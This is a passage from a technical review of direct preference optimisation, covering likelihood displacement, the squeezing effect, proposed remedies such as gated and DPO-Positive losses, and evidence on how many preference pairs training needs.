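The margin changes by $w|g_c - g_r|^2$, which is never negative. But the chosen response becomes more likely only if $|g_c|^2$ is larger than $g_c\cdot g_r$, which measures how much raising one response also raises the other. Suppose $g_c$ has length 1, $g_r$ has length 2 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. Their dot product is 1.6, so the log-probability of the chosen response changes by $-0.6w$ and that of the rejected one by $-2.4w$. The margin grows by $1.8w$ and the loss falls, although both responses have become less likely.

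This requires the chosen and rejected gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected one to be longer. Both conditions are common. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a language and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients overlap. A token's gradient is short when the model already gives that token a high probability, so SFT on the chosen responses shortens $g_c$. A rejected response from another model still has a low probability and keeps its long gradient. A longer rejected response also adds more token gradients to the sum.

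A more general argument also predicts some decline in the probability of the chosen responses, though the decline is not inevitable. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews this argument, which uses the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the reference model. This average equals minus a KL divergence, so it cannot be positive. If SFT has made the chosen responses typical of the reference model, any change to the model should therefore lower their log-probability on average. The argument's conclusion that DPO inevitably does this is too strong, because the pairs in a finite dataset are not random draws from the reference model, and some DPO runs do raise the probability of the chosen responses.

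### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for when the chosen responses' log-probability falls while the loss improves. They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one token as the answer. After one epoch of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred token's probability before training and at its lowest, averaged over ten prompts.

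| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, as well as another form of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, other forms of Sure |

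Earlier work had blamed the effect on limited model capacity, interference between many examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues found that none of these is necessary. Training on a single prompt with one-token answers was enough to produce the effect, and the results were similar when they skipped SFT or replaced DPO with IPO.

At each position, the network computes a hidden embedding, a vector that summarises the text so far. Each token also has a vector, called its unembedding. The dot product of the hidden embedding and a token's unembedding is that token's logit, the score that softmax turns into a probability. Training widens the gap between two tokens' logits by moving the hidden embedding along the difference between the tokens' unembeddings.

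Suppose only one coordinate matters, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5, and the model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never". Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives +0.5, which points towards "Yes". If the model starts with 85% on "No", 10% on "Yes" and 5% on "Never", then once the margin between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1 nat, "Yes" has 86% and "No" only 13%. The subtraction cancels whatever two similar tokens have in common, and what remains may have little to do with the preferred token.

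For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter too. Every position uses the same unembeddings, so a change that training makes at one position carries over to another in proportion to the dot product of their hidden embeddings. From this Razin and colleagues derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}=H_c\cdot H_r-|H_c|^2,$$

where $H_c$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all token positions in the chosen response, and $H_r$ is the same sum for the rejected one. It has the same form as the condition for a falling chosen response, $g_c\cdot g_r>|g_c|^2$, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. The score is an approximation. Its derivation treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter, and it replaces a set of varying coefficients, mostly positive in the models they checked, with 1. But it takes only one pass of the model over the data, before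 any training.

To test it, they sorted UltraFeedback by CHES score, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, and trained a separate model on each subset. In every model they tried, the probability of the chosen responses fell more as the score increased. On the lowest-scoring pairs, it rose. Edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict the effect, although Pal and colleagues had suggested it as a cause earlier in 2024. Similar wording is therefore a poor guide to how similar the model's representations are, at least in a dataset where different models wrote the responses. The test is weaker evidence about pairs that differ in a single digit or word. High-scoring pairs also tended to have a longer rejected response, because nearly all hidden embeddings have positive dot products and more tokens add more of them.

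### When a model trained to refuse stops refusing

Razin and colleagues then looked for practical harm. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, had a model write two responses to each, and used a judge model to mark refusals as better than answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

This training was meant to make the models refuse more, but the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses in the preference pair were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Training pushed one refusal below another, much as it had pushed "Never" below "No", and probability moved to compliant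 responses.

Pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, and so did a training set containing only pairs in which both responses complied. In both cases, the two responses in each pair are of the same type, and such pairs tended to have high CHES scores even after an adjustment for length.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores made the refusal rate rise instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but keeping more made the rate fall again. A developer who filters this strictly needs to start with roughly seven to twenty times as many pairs as the run will use, though a dataset that mostly paired refusals with compliant responses would presumably lose far fewer.

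On-policy data, in which each model had written both of its responses, did not prevent displacement or the loss of refusals here. Training on human-labelled responses from a range of other models caused neither. This is some evidence against the common advice to use a model's own responses, though that advice rests partly on a different mechanism.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, asked what happens to all the other outputs when training pushes one down. Consider a single next-token choice. The softmax function gives token $i$ the probability $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, where $z_i$ is its logit. A gradient step of size $a$ that lowers the log-probability of token $r$ changes the logits as follows:

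$$z_r\to z_r-a(1-p_r),\qquad z_i\to z_i+a\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token.}$$

The other tokens therefore share the gain in proportion to their probabilities, so a token at 70% receives 70 times the boost of a token at 1%. The table shows the result for four tokens and a step size of 1.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| After one push on A | 59.5% | 28.0% | 11.3% | 1.2% |
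| After one push on B | 87.7% | 5.6% | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| After one push on D | 80.3% | 13.9% | 5.6% | 0.2% |
| After five pushes on D | 99.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

Pushing down A, the most likely token, lowers it by about 10 points and raises every alternative, as intended. Pushing down D, which the model hardly ever produces, takes only 0.8 points from D but 9.5 points from B and C, which nobody had rejected, and all of this probability goes to A. The push is also stronger on rarer tokens. Its strength on the rejected token's logit is $1-p_r$, which is 0.30 for A and 0.99 for D. After five pushes on D, B's probability falls from one in five to one in 170.

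Ren and Sutherland proved that the rejected token always loses probability and that the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. More of the remaining tokens lose probability when the distribution is more concentrated and the rejected token is rarer. In one simulation with 50 options, they pushed down an option with a probability of about one in 100,000, and even fairly likely options collapsed in favour of the top one. Language models also usually concentrate their probability on a few tokens, out of vocabularies of tens of thousands.

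DPO also pushes the chosen response up. At the first token where the two responses differ, the preceding text is the same, so the terms in $p_i$ cancel. If the logits moved independently, the chosen token would gain probability and no squeezing would occur. After that token the two responses have different histories, so nothing cancels directly, and the shared weights carry the effects of the downward push into other contexts. Ren and Sutherland left the interaction between the two pushes to later work. The squeezing effect is therefore a well-supported explanation of what happens in DPO, but it is proved only for a single softmax with one downward push.

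The evidence comes from models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from the Anthropic dialogues or UltraFeedback. During DPO they tracked the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. In the run they use to illustrate the effect, all of these eventually became less likely. They also recorded the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 nats in eight epochs. The missing probability had gone to the tokens the model already ranked highest, which need not form a good answer and may produce repeated phrases.

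More SFT before DPO made the decline faster, as the theory predicts, because SFT concentrates the distribution and leaves the rejected responses less likely. The sigmoid factor in the DPO gradient weakens the push on well-separated pairs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, argues that this weakening is often insufficient for "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already found unlikely.

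Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones, so that the rejected responses are already likely when DPO starts pushing them down. Before DPO, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way won about 47% of comparisons against one given standard SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. These comparisons left out degenerate responses, which were less common with the new method, so they may understate the benefit.

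### Off-policy and repeated rejection

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, describe a similar decline in three stages. The rejected response's probability drops sharply, training then only suppresses rejected responses, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. They argue theoretically that the loss gradient with respect to the rejected probability is larger than that for the chosen probability by a factor of $\pi_\theta(y_c)/\pi_\theta(y_r)$, which grows without limit. This imbalance depends on the choice of units, because the gradients with respect to log-probabilities are always equal in size and both shrink as the margin grows. Their experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula.

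One toy model is a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses serve as chosen, four as rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. When the chosen and rejected responses all start at a probability of 0.12, the chosen ones rise at first, as they should. With further training they decline, and the two unseen responses gain. Starting the responses at 0.02 instead imitates off-policy data. The best results come when both the chosen and rejected responses start high. The correct response then peaks at about 0.6, and little probability goes to the unseen ones.

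The toy network trains on the same few pairs for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas a language model usually sees each pair once or a few times. Yan and colleagues reply that individual tokens recur in many responses, so training may lower the same token's probability repeatedly even in a single epoch. That is plausible, but the toy model then shows only the direction of the effect, not its timing.

The language-model tests used Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters and mathematics problems. Each of the 5,826 on-policy pairs contained the best and worst of eight attempts by the model itself, as ranked by GPT-4. In the off-policy pairs, the chosen responses were the dataset's own solutions and the rejected ones came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The figures are the share of answers that received full marks from GPT-4, averaged over two test sets.

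| Chosen responses | Rejected responses | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8% | 46.6% |

The 13B results fit the squeezing account well. Both settings with off-policy rejected responses left the model worse than before DPO, while both with on-policy ones did not. The 33B results hardly fit it, since fully off-policy data came within a point of fully on-policy data. Combining off-policy chosen responses with on-policy rejected ones brought almost no gain at either size. This combination matches a common recipe in mathematics, which uses the textbook solution as the chosen response and the model's own mistake as the rejected one.

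Displacement and squeezing call for somewhat different precautions. Displacement is worst when the model represents the two responses as nearly the same, whoever wrote them, while squeezing is worst when the rejected response was already unlikely and training keeps lowering its probability. Training on the model's own responses helps with squeezing but can worsen displacement, because two samples from one model are often alike. On-policy pairs with a clear difference in quality avoid both problems. Yan and colleagues took a step towards this by discarding problems on which all eight attempts were good or all eight were bad.

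### Holding up the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to penalise any fall in the chosen response. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the margin $m$ in the loss with

$$m-\lambda\max\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\right).$$

The extra term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty when it is less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$, if the chosen response gains 5 nats and the rejected one loses 5, the loss is 0.313, as in standard DPO. If they lose 20 and 30 nats, the margin is still 10 but the loss is 1.313, whereas standard DPO would still give 0.313.

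A simpler, related method adds an ordinary SFT term on the chosen responses to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that this term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by CHES score raised refusals further. If the fall in the chosen responses' probability would have been harmless, either kind of term needlessly ties the model to their particular wording, which is unhelpful when they are only the better of two mediocre answers.

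One can instead weaken the push on the rejected response. Yan and colleagues tried this by giving rejected responses a separate, smaller beta. On a poem-writing task, with beta at 0.1 for chosen responses, performance stopped improving consistently once the beta for rejected responses went below about 0.08. They suggest that too small a value makes DPO behave more like SFT and generalise less well.

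Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the push only where the squeezing account says it does harm. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio in the DPO loss by a gate,

$$g=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.10)\big),$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model currently gives to the rejected response's tokens. At a mean of 0.2 the gate is 0.99 and training proceeds almost as usual. At 0.1 it is 0.5, at 0.05 it is 0.08, and it never falls below 0.007. Gating also shrinks the margin that the loss sees, so the sigmoid factor stays larger and the chosen response keeps receiving an upward push for longer.

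The next table gives their results for Pythia-410M, a small open model, on the Anthropic dialogues. All figures are changes in nats from the SFT model. Cal-DPO adds a term that pulls each response's implicit reward towards a fixed target.

| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | +8.9 | −12.2 | −20.3 |
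| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |

Standard DPO has the widest margin, but only because the log-probability of the rejected responses fell by more (26.4 nats) than that of the chosen ones (11.9 nats). IPO and gated DPO have equal margins but very different effects on unrelated text. Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the chosen responses here, but it reduced the damage to unrelated ones. Cal-DPO does nearly as well as gated DPO by limiting the rewards themselves, which suggests that detecting unlikely rejected responses is one of several workable approaches.

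The gate raised the probability of the chosen responses in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Standard DPO changed their log-probability by between −11.9 and +1.1 nats, so there was little to correct in some runs. The evidence that gating improves the models' answers is weak. Gated models won between 52.0% and 68.7% of comparisons with their ungated counterparts, but on only 30 prompts. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error would be about nine percentage points. The right threshold also varies with the model and dataset.

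### Evidence that negative updates help

Weakening the push on rejected responses is justified only if that push does more harm than good. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that it does. They object that the squeezing analysis describes a single downward push, whereas DPO combines upward and downward pushes over thousands of updates. To separate the effects of the two, they took the fully trained model's answers to held-out prompts. At each earlier checkpoint, they measured whether the upward part of the gradient, on chosen responses, and the downward part, on rejected ones, each moved the model towards or away from those answers.

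Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B were trained on UltraFeedback. For Pythia, on held-out prompts from the same dataset, the upward updates accounted for most of the movement towards the final answers. On prompts from the Anthropic helpfulness data, which neither model had trained on, the upward updates at first moved the model towards its final answers, while the downward updates pushed it away from them. Later in training, these roles reversed.

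A model can move towards its final answers without improving, since the final model could be bad. So Wang and colleagues also removed each part during the phase when it opposed this movement. Both removals lowered the win rate, which suggests that the opposition was a useful restraint. They then built a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the upward updates to the downward ones, and it beat standard DPO on all three models they tried, over three random seeds. This fits the Olmo 3 experiment in which imitating the chosen responses lowered scores and contrasting them with rejected ones raised them.

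This schedule is nearly the opposite of gating, which reduces the downward push as training proceeds and rejected responses become rare. Both studies report gains over standard DPO. The opposite methods may both have helped because the training runs differed. Wang and colleagues tuned theirs for stability, while Mouiche and Bahi trained for five or six epochs and saw severe squeezing in some models. Neither study tested the other's method, so it is unclear whether a late downward push helps once squeezing has begun.

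### The chosen reward as a warning sign

Since a margin can hide all this, developers need to watch another number. The customer-service study, *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, recommends the chosen reward, which is the log of the ratio between the chosen response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. The study trained a 9-billion-parameter model on just 161 pairs and gives full figures for three of its 16 configurations.

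| Training | Chosen reward | Margin | Pairs ranked correctly | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Best average score, and deployed |
| 150 steps | −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking tasks collapsed |
| 150 steps, higher learning rate, lower beta | −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Airline and retail tasks collapsed |

Anyone choosing by margin or ranking accuracy would have deployed the last model. The only difference between the first two models is that one trained for 50 more steps at the same settings. Those extra steps only repeated pairs the model had already seen, because at eight pairs per step, 100 steps already make about five passes over the data. The evidence comes from one model and one benchmark, and the pairs came from the same tasks used for scoring.

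The size of a fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor guide to how harmful it is. In the one-token experiments, Llama-3-8B's harmless switch from one form of "Yes" to another corresponds to a chosen reward of about −3.5 nats. OLMo-1B's shift away from "No" corresponds to about −4.4 nats, but some of that probability goes to "Yes", which reverses the answer.

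## How many pairs are needed, and can there be too many?

Published DPO runs have used from fewer than a hundred pairs to well over 300,000. Developers have trained useful models on very large sets and on small ones, such as the 161 pairs in the customer-service study. Most experiments that vary dataset size add new prompts, each with one pair. (Making extra pairs from the same prompts can have quite different effects.) In 2024, such experiments suggested that more data was generally better, but later work found that the gains can peak and then reverse.

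### Size curves in 2024

The most systematic early test came from Bernardelle and Demartini (2024), in *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*. They trained OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, an open chat model, on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each of three preference datasets. They used three random seeds for each size and dataset, which gave 45 models, and trained another 15 on subsets of the pooled datasets. Each model's score is the percentage of MT-Bench comparisons it won against the starting model, minus the percentage it lost.

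| Training data | Pairs at 100% | Best gain (points) | Average gain over the five sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara, conversations | 6,048 | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Orca, questions and answers | 10,320 | 8.5 | 3.9 |
| UltraFeedback, questions and answers | 50,880 | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| All three pooled | 67,248 | 19.1 | 15.4 |

Gains tended to rise with the amount of data, but unevenly. On the pooled data, they dipped at 60% of the pairs (about 40,000) and then recovered. MT-Bench has only 80 questions with two turns each, so differences of a few points between neighbouring dataset sizes may be noise. Two of the three runs followed nearly the same curve, while the third differed from them, mostly at intermediate dataset sizes.

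The larger gaps in the table are more informative. UltraFeedback had more than eight times as many pairs as Capybara, yet its best gain was less than one point higher. The pooled subsets averaged about 40,000 pairs, fewer than the full UltraFeedback set, yet their average gain was nearly double UltraFeedback's best, so size cannot explain the difference. Variety is the most obvious possible explanation, though three quarters of the pooled pairs came from UltraFeedback, and it is a little surprising that the remaining quarter made so much difference.

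Tulu 3 studied the same question on a larger scale later that year. Its models improved as the number of unique prompts grew, and the final mixes contained about 271,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,000 for the 70-billion-parameter one.

### Where the gains reverse

Olmo 3, released in late 2025, tested training on increasing numbers of pairs in which a large model had written the chosen response and a small one the rejected response. Scores on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares chat answers, and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data left them unchanged or lowered them. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had not levelled off when the other two began to drop. Early experiments with pairs labelled by a GPT model showed similar trends.

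No single dataset size suited every task, so the developers treated size as a hyperparameter, a setting chosen by trying several values and comparing the results. They varied it together with the learning rate and chose the final runs below. The last column shows the learning rate summed over all steps, scaled so that the first model's total is 1.

| Olmo 3 model | Pairs | Steps | Peak learning rate | Summed learning rate |
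|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning | 150,000 | 1,170 | 0.00000008 | 1 |
| 32B, reasoning | 200,000 | 1,560 | 0.00000007 | 1.2 |
| 7B, direct answers | 260,000 | 2,030 | 0.000001 | 22 |

All three final sizes exceed the point at which scores on AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic stopped improving, because the developers wanted a compromise across many tasks. They also read the models' answers and considered their length when making the final choice.

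The drop between 100,000 and 200,000 pairs could come entirely from too much training rather than from the extra prompts, so it doesn't show that a model can have too many preference pairs. Every run in the sweep lasted one epoch with 128 pairs per batch, so doubling the pairs also doubled the number of steps, from about 780 to 1,560. The learning rate declined steadily to zero over each run, however long, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps doubled too.

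The developers lean towards this explanation. They describe dataset size and learning rate as two ways of controlling the total amount of optimisation, and they cite theoretical work on early stopping. The explanation also fits the 2024 over-optimisation study, in which the best checkpoint under weak constraints came a quarter of the way through the first epoch. If it is right, surplus pairs are harmless in themselves, and a developer could use them all at a lower learning rate. One could test this by doubling the batch size whenever the dataset doubles, which keeps the number of steps constant. The Olmo 3 sweep kept the batch size fixed, so it shows that a longer pass over more data can hurt, but not whether the extra steps or the extra data are responsible.

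The table also shows that the number of pairs determines little of the total training. The 7-billion-parameter model for direct answers used 1.7 times as many pairs as its reasoning counterpart, but its summed learning rate was 22 times as large.

The choice of prompts also mattered when the number of pairs was fixed. The developers compared mixes of 100,000 pairs, starting from a nearly uniform sample of their prompt pool. Replacing half of such a sample with prompts from a single domain did not reliably help in that domain, and extra coding prompts lowered coding scores. Mixes the developers designed by hand with these results in mind beat the uniform sample.

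### A few thousand pairs for one fault

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, targeted a single fault rather than general improvement, and got a large effect from a few thousand pairs. Their models sometimes repeated passages, or fell into a loop that continued until the context window was full. They collected prompts that had triggered this and built about 40,000 pairs, each with a clean response as chosen and a repetitive one as rejected. For each model they then kept only pairs in which both responses had low perplexity, meaning that the text was likely enough under the model that it could have generated it.

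| Model | Pairs | Responses with repetition | Responses with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | About 7,000 | 11.7% → 3.55% | 2.19% → 0.42% |
| 29 billion parameters | About 6,000 | 20.43% → 8.71% | 9.41% → 2.42% |

The percentages are for test prompts that tend to provoke the fault, so they overstate how common it is in ordinary use. This was an easy problem for DPO, partly because a simple rule defines the fault (for instance, a string of more than 100 characters twice in a row), so the labels contain few errors. Every pair also targets the same fault, whereas a general dataset favours accuracy in one pair and warmth in the next. Kutalev and Markoff report only one dataset size per model, so although 7,000 pairs worked, the minimum could be far lower.

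Training a model to change one behaviour can also change others. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep its correct answers when a user argues against them, using between 20% and 100% of a dataset built for this purpose. As the amount of data increased, the rate at which misleading arguments overturned correct answers soon stopped falling. But the model also became less willing to correct its wrong answers when the user was right, and this side effect kept growing. Past a certain dataset size, extra pairs mostly made the model more stubborn, which a test of only the intended behaviour would have missed.

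In other experiments with small datasets, adding pairs made less difference. In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025), DPO models trained on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of the constraints in their instructions, respectively. The extra pairs came from sampling more responses and may not have added any prompts, so these results are weaker evidence about the value of new prompts.

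Results vary widely with only hundreds of pairs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) used 65 to 325 pairs to improve a small model's sonnets, and the best gain was 0.28 points on a measure of text overlap. By contrast, training on the 161 customer-service pairs produced a model fit to deploy, but after 50 more steps the model failed at banking tasks. A few hundred pairs can evidently change a model a lot, but it is less certain that the change will be useful.

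### Clean pairs against many pairs

Kutalev and Markoff also tried to improve the general performance of their 7-billion-parameter model across ten kinds of task. They used three datasets and compared each resulting model side by side with the SFT model.

| Dataset | Pairs | Epochs | Learning rate | Steps | Wins against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their original collection, written by other models | 200,000 | 1 | 0.0000001 | 780 | 57% |
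| That collection plus a public one, filtered by perplexity | 380,000 | 2 | 0.00000001 | 2,970 | 64% |
| The model's own responses, with unanimous labels | 11,000 | 6 | 0.0000001 | 260 | 64% |

The smallest dataset, with 11,000 pairs, matched one 35 times its size without making the model worse at any of the ten tasks. The larger filtered set caused slight declines on two. The learning rate multiplied by the number of steps was almost the same for both runs, about 0.00003 and 0.000026, so the model's weights may have changed by a similar amount in each. The datasets also differed in who wrote the responses, how people labelled them and how often training repeated them, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

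Unanimous labels probably helped. Kutalev and Markoff had three assessors judge each pair and kept only the pairs on which all three agreed. If each assessor sides with the majority of people three times in four, all three agree on about 44% of pairs, and fewer than 4% of those shared labels are wrong, compared with a quarter of single labels. At that rate, collecting 11,000 unanimous pairs would take about 75,000 judgements, so even a small dataset of this kind can require a lot of labelling.

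A cheaper approach is to let models find the doubtful pairs. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, begin by training a small model with DPO on a random sample of the data. They then calculate this model's margin for every pair in the full dataset, and take a second margin from the score gap of a separate reward model. After converting each margin into a rough probability that the label is right, they combine the two:

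$$p=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both sources give 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5, and the pair drops down the ranking. The formula assumes the two sources make independent errors. The sources' margins were only weakly correlated on UltraFeedback, so each adds information the other lacks, unless one is mostly noise.

Deng and colleagues found that training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback, around 6,000 pairs, beat training on all of it by 3 to 8 points on AlpacaEval 2, with various Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. They also applied their selection method to iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses for each round of training. Training on a quarter of the data then improved results by roughly 3 points.

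It is harder to say how much of this comes from better pairs. With the same number of epochs and batch size, training on a tenth of the data takes a tenth of the steps, and chat scores are among those that fell when the Olmo 3 developers trained on more pairs. A full dataset may give worse results than its best tenth partly because it leads to overtraining. The effect of the selection itself is the difference in results between a selected tenth and a random tenth, which will usually differ from the gap between a selected tenth and the whole.

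Deng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for selecting pairs by margin. When noise flips some labels, pairs contradict one another and the best-fitting parameters shrink towards zero. Pairs with large margins are less likely to have flipped labels, so selecting them counteracts this shrinkage. But contradictory labels also keep the optimum of the DPO loss finite, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that training on pairs the model can fully separate needs regularisation or early stopping. Cleaning a dataset therefore gives a developer more reason to stop early.

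Selection can also go too far. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five open preference datasets on eight models and 14 benchmarks, using the same training settings, and found that the Tulu 3 mix performed best. They then used a language model to rate the prompts and a reward model to score the responses. In four of the datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in 20% to 30% of pairs.

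The researchers kept pairs from all five datasets if the prompt was well written, the reward model agreed with the label, and the chosen response scored reasonably high. Removing duplicates left 170,000 pairs. They later restored 17,000 pairs on mathematics and coding, and finally 3,000 pairs on information-seeking and reasoning whose prompts were of only average quality. The table gives average benchmark scores for four of the eight models.

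| Starting model | SFT | Tulu 3 mix (271,000) | 170,000 selected | 187,000 selected | 190,000 selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 56.6 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 61.6 | 62.1 |
| SmolLM 3, 3B | 46.6 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| SmolLM 2, 1.7B | 34.0 | 35.3 | 34.8 | 36.2 | 36.6 |

The first selection was only slightly better than the Tulu 3 mix, and worse on two of the eight models. It had removed too many of the pairs that teach a model to follow instructions, and the Llama model scored lower on tests of coding, mathematics and precise instruction-following. Both additions then raised the average score of every model. The second is the more surprising, since its 3,000 pairs make up less than 2% of the dataset and the filter had originally rejected them. The gains were small, between 0.2 and 0.7 points, but an improvement on all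 eight models is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

A selected set of 190,000 pairs outperformed a set of 271,000, but adding pairs within the selected set still helped. These findings are compatible if the value of a new pair depends on whether its label is correct and whether it covers something the others do not. Djuhera and colleagues also found that filtering on a single signal, such as prompt quality, was not enough.

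### What theory can promise

One can solve the guarantee for PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, for the number of pairs $N$. To keep the trained model within $\varepsilon$ of the best one, it requires about

$$N\approx\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal{X}|\,|\mathcal{A}|^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

pairs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Take one prompt with three possible responses, good coverage ($C^*=1.1$), a largest reward of 1 and a tolerance of 0.1. The formula gives about 2,700 pairs, which is a lot for such a small problem but at least possible. For responses of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, however, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses. The requirement grows with the square of that number.

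Other theories avoid this by assuming, as Deng and colleagues also do, that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of a response. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/N}$, however many responses are possible. The last layer of a 7-billion-parameter model typically has 4,096 features, for which $\sqrt{d/N}$ falls to 0.1 at about 410,000 pairs. The similarity to a realistic dataset size is accidental, because the full bound multiplies $\sqrt{d/N}$ by factors for coverage and the range of rewards, which nobody knows for a real language model, and because DPO changes the features as it trains.

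The shape of the curve is still useful. If the error falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, halving it takes four times as many pairs, which is consistent with the diminishing returns in many of these experiments. The theory does not predict the declines beyond the peak, because it describes the solution of a suitably restrained problem, and a run that has gone on too long does not end at that solution.

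A simpler calculation shows how much label errors raise the number of pairs needed. At the start of training every margin is zero, so each pair pushes the parameters along $g_c-g_r$ with the same weight, $\beta/2$. Swapping the label reverses that push. If a random fraction $\rho$ of the labels is wrong, the average push is multiplied by $1-2\rho$, while the scatter between pairs stays about the same. Restoring the original signal-to-noise ratio of the average takes $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many pairs.

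| Wrong labels | Pairs needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.6 |
| 20% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 25 |

If every disagreement that Djuhera and colleagues found were a labelling error, their datasets would need about three to six times as many pairs as clean ones. The true factor is probably lower, because reward models make mistakes too. The calculation also covers only random errors. In the data that Kutalev and Markoff collected, the longer response won in 56% to 78% of pairs, depending on the task. Where assessors favour length for its own sake, training on more pairs only strengthens that bias in the model.

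### What a minimum would have to specify

Anyone stating a minimum number of pairs has to specify which behaviour should improve and what must not get worse. One of the five datasets that Djuhera and colleagues tested contains only coding pairs. Those pairs were enough to raise the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, but they also lowered its score on a set of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1. The average over all 14 benchmarks hardly changed.

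The starting model also matters, even among models of similar size and ability. In the same study, OLMo 2 (1 billion parameters) averaged 33.3 before DPO and SmolLM 2 (1.7 billion) averaged 34.0. DPO on the Tulu 3 mix raised OLMo 2's average by 4.3 points and SmolLM 2's by 1.3. If the goal were a two-point gain, this dataset would be enough for OLMo 2 but not for SmolLM 2.

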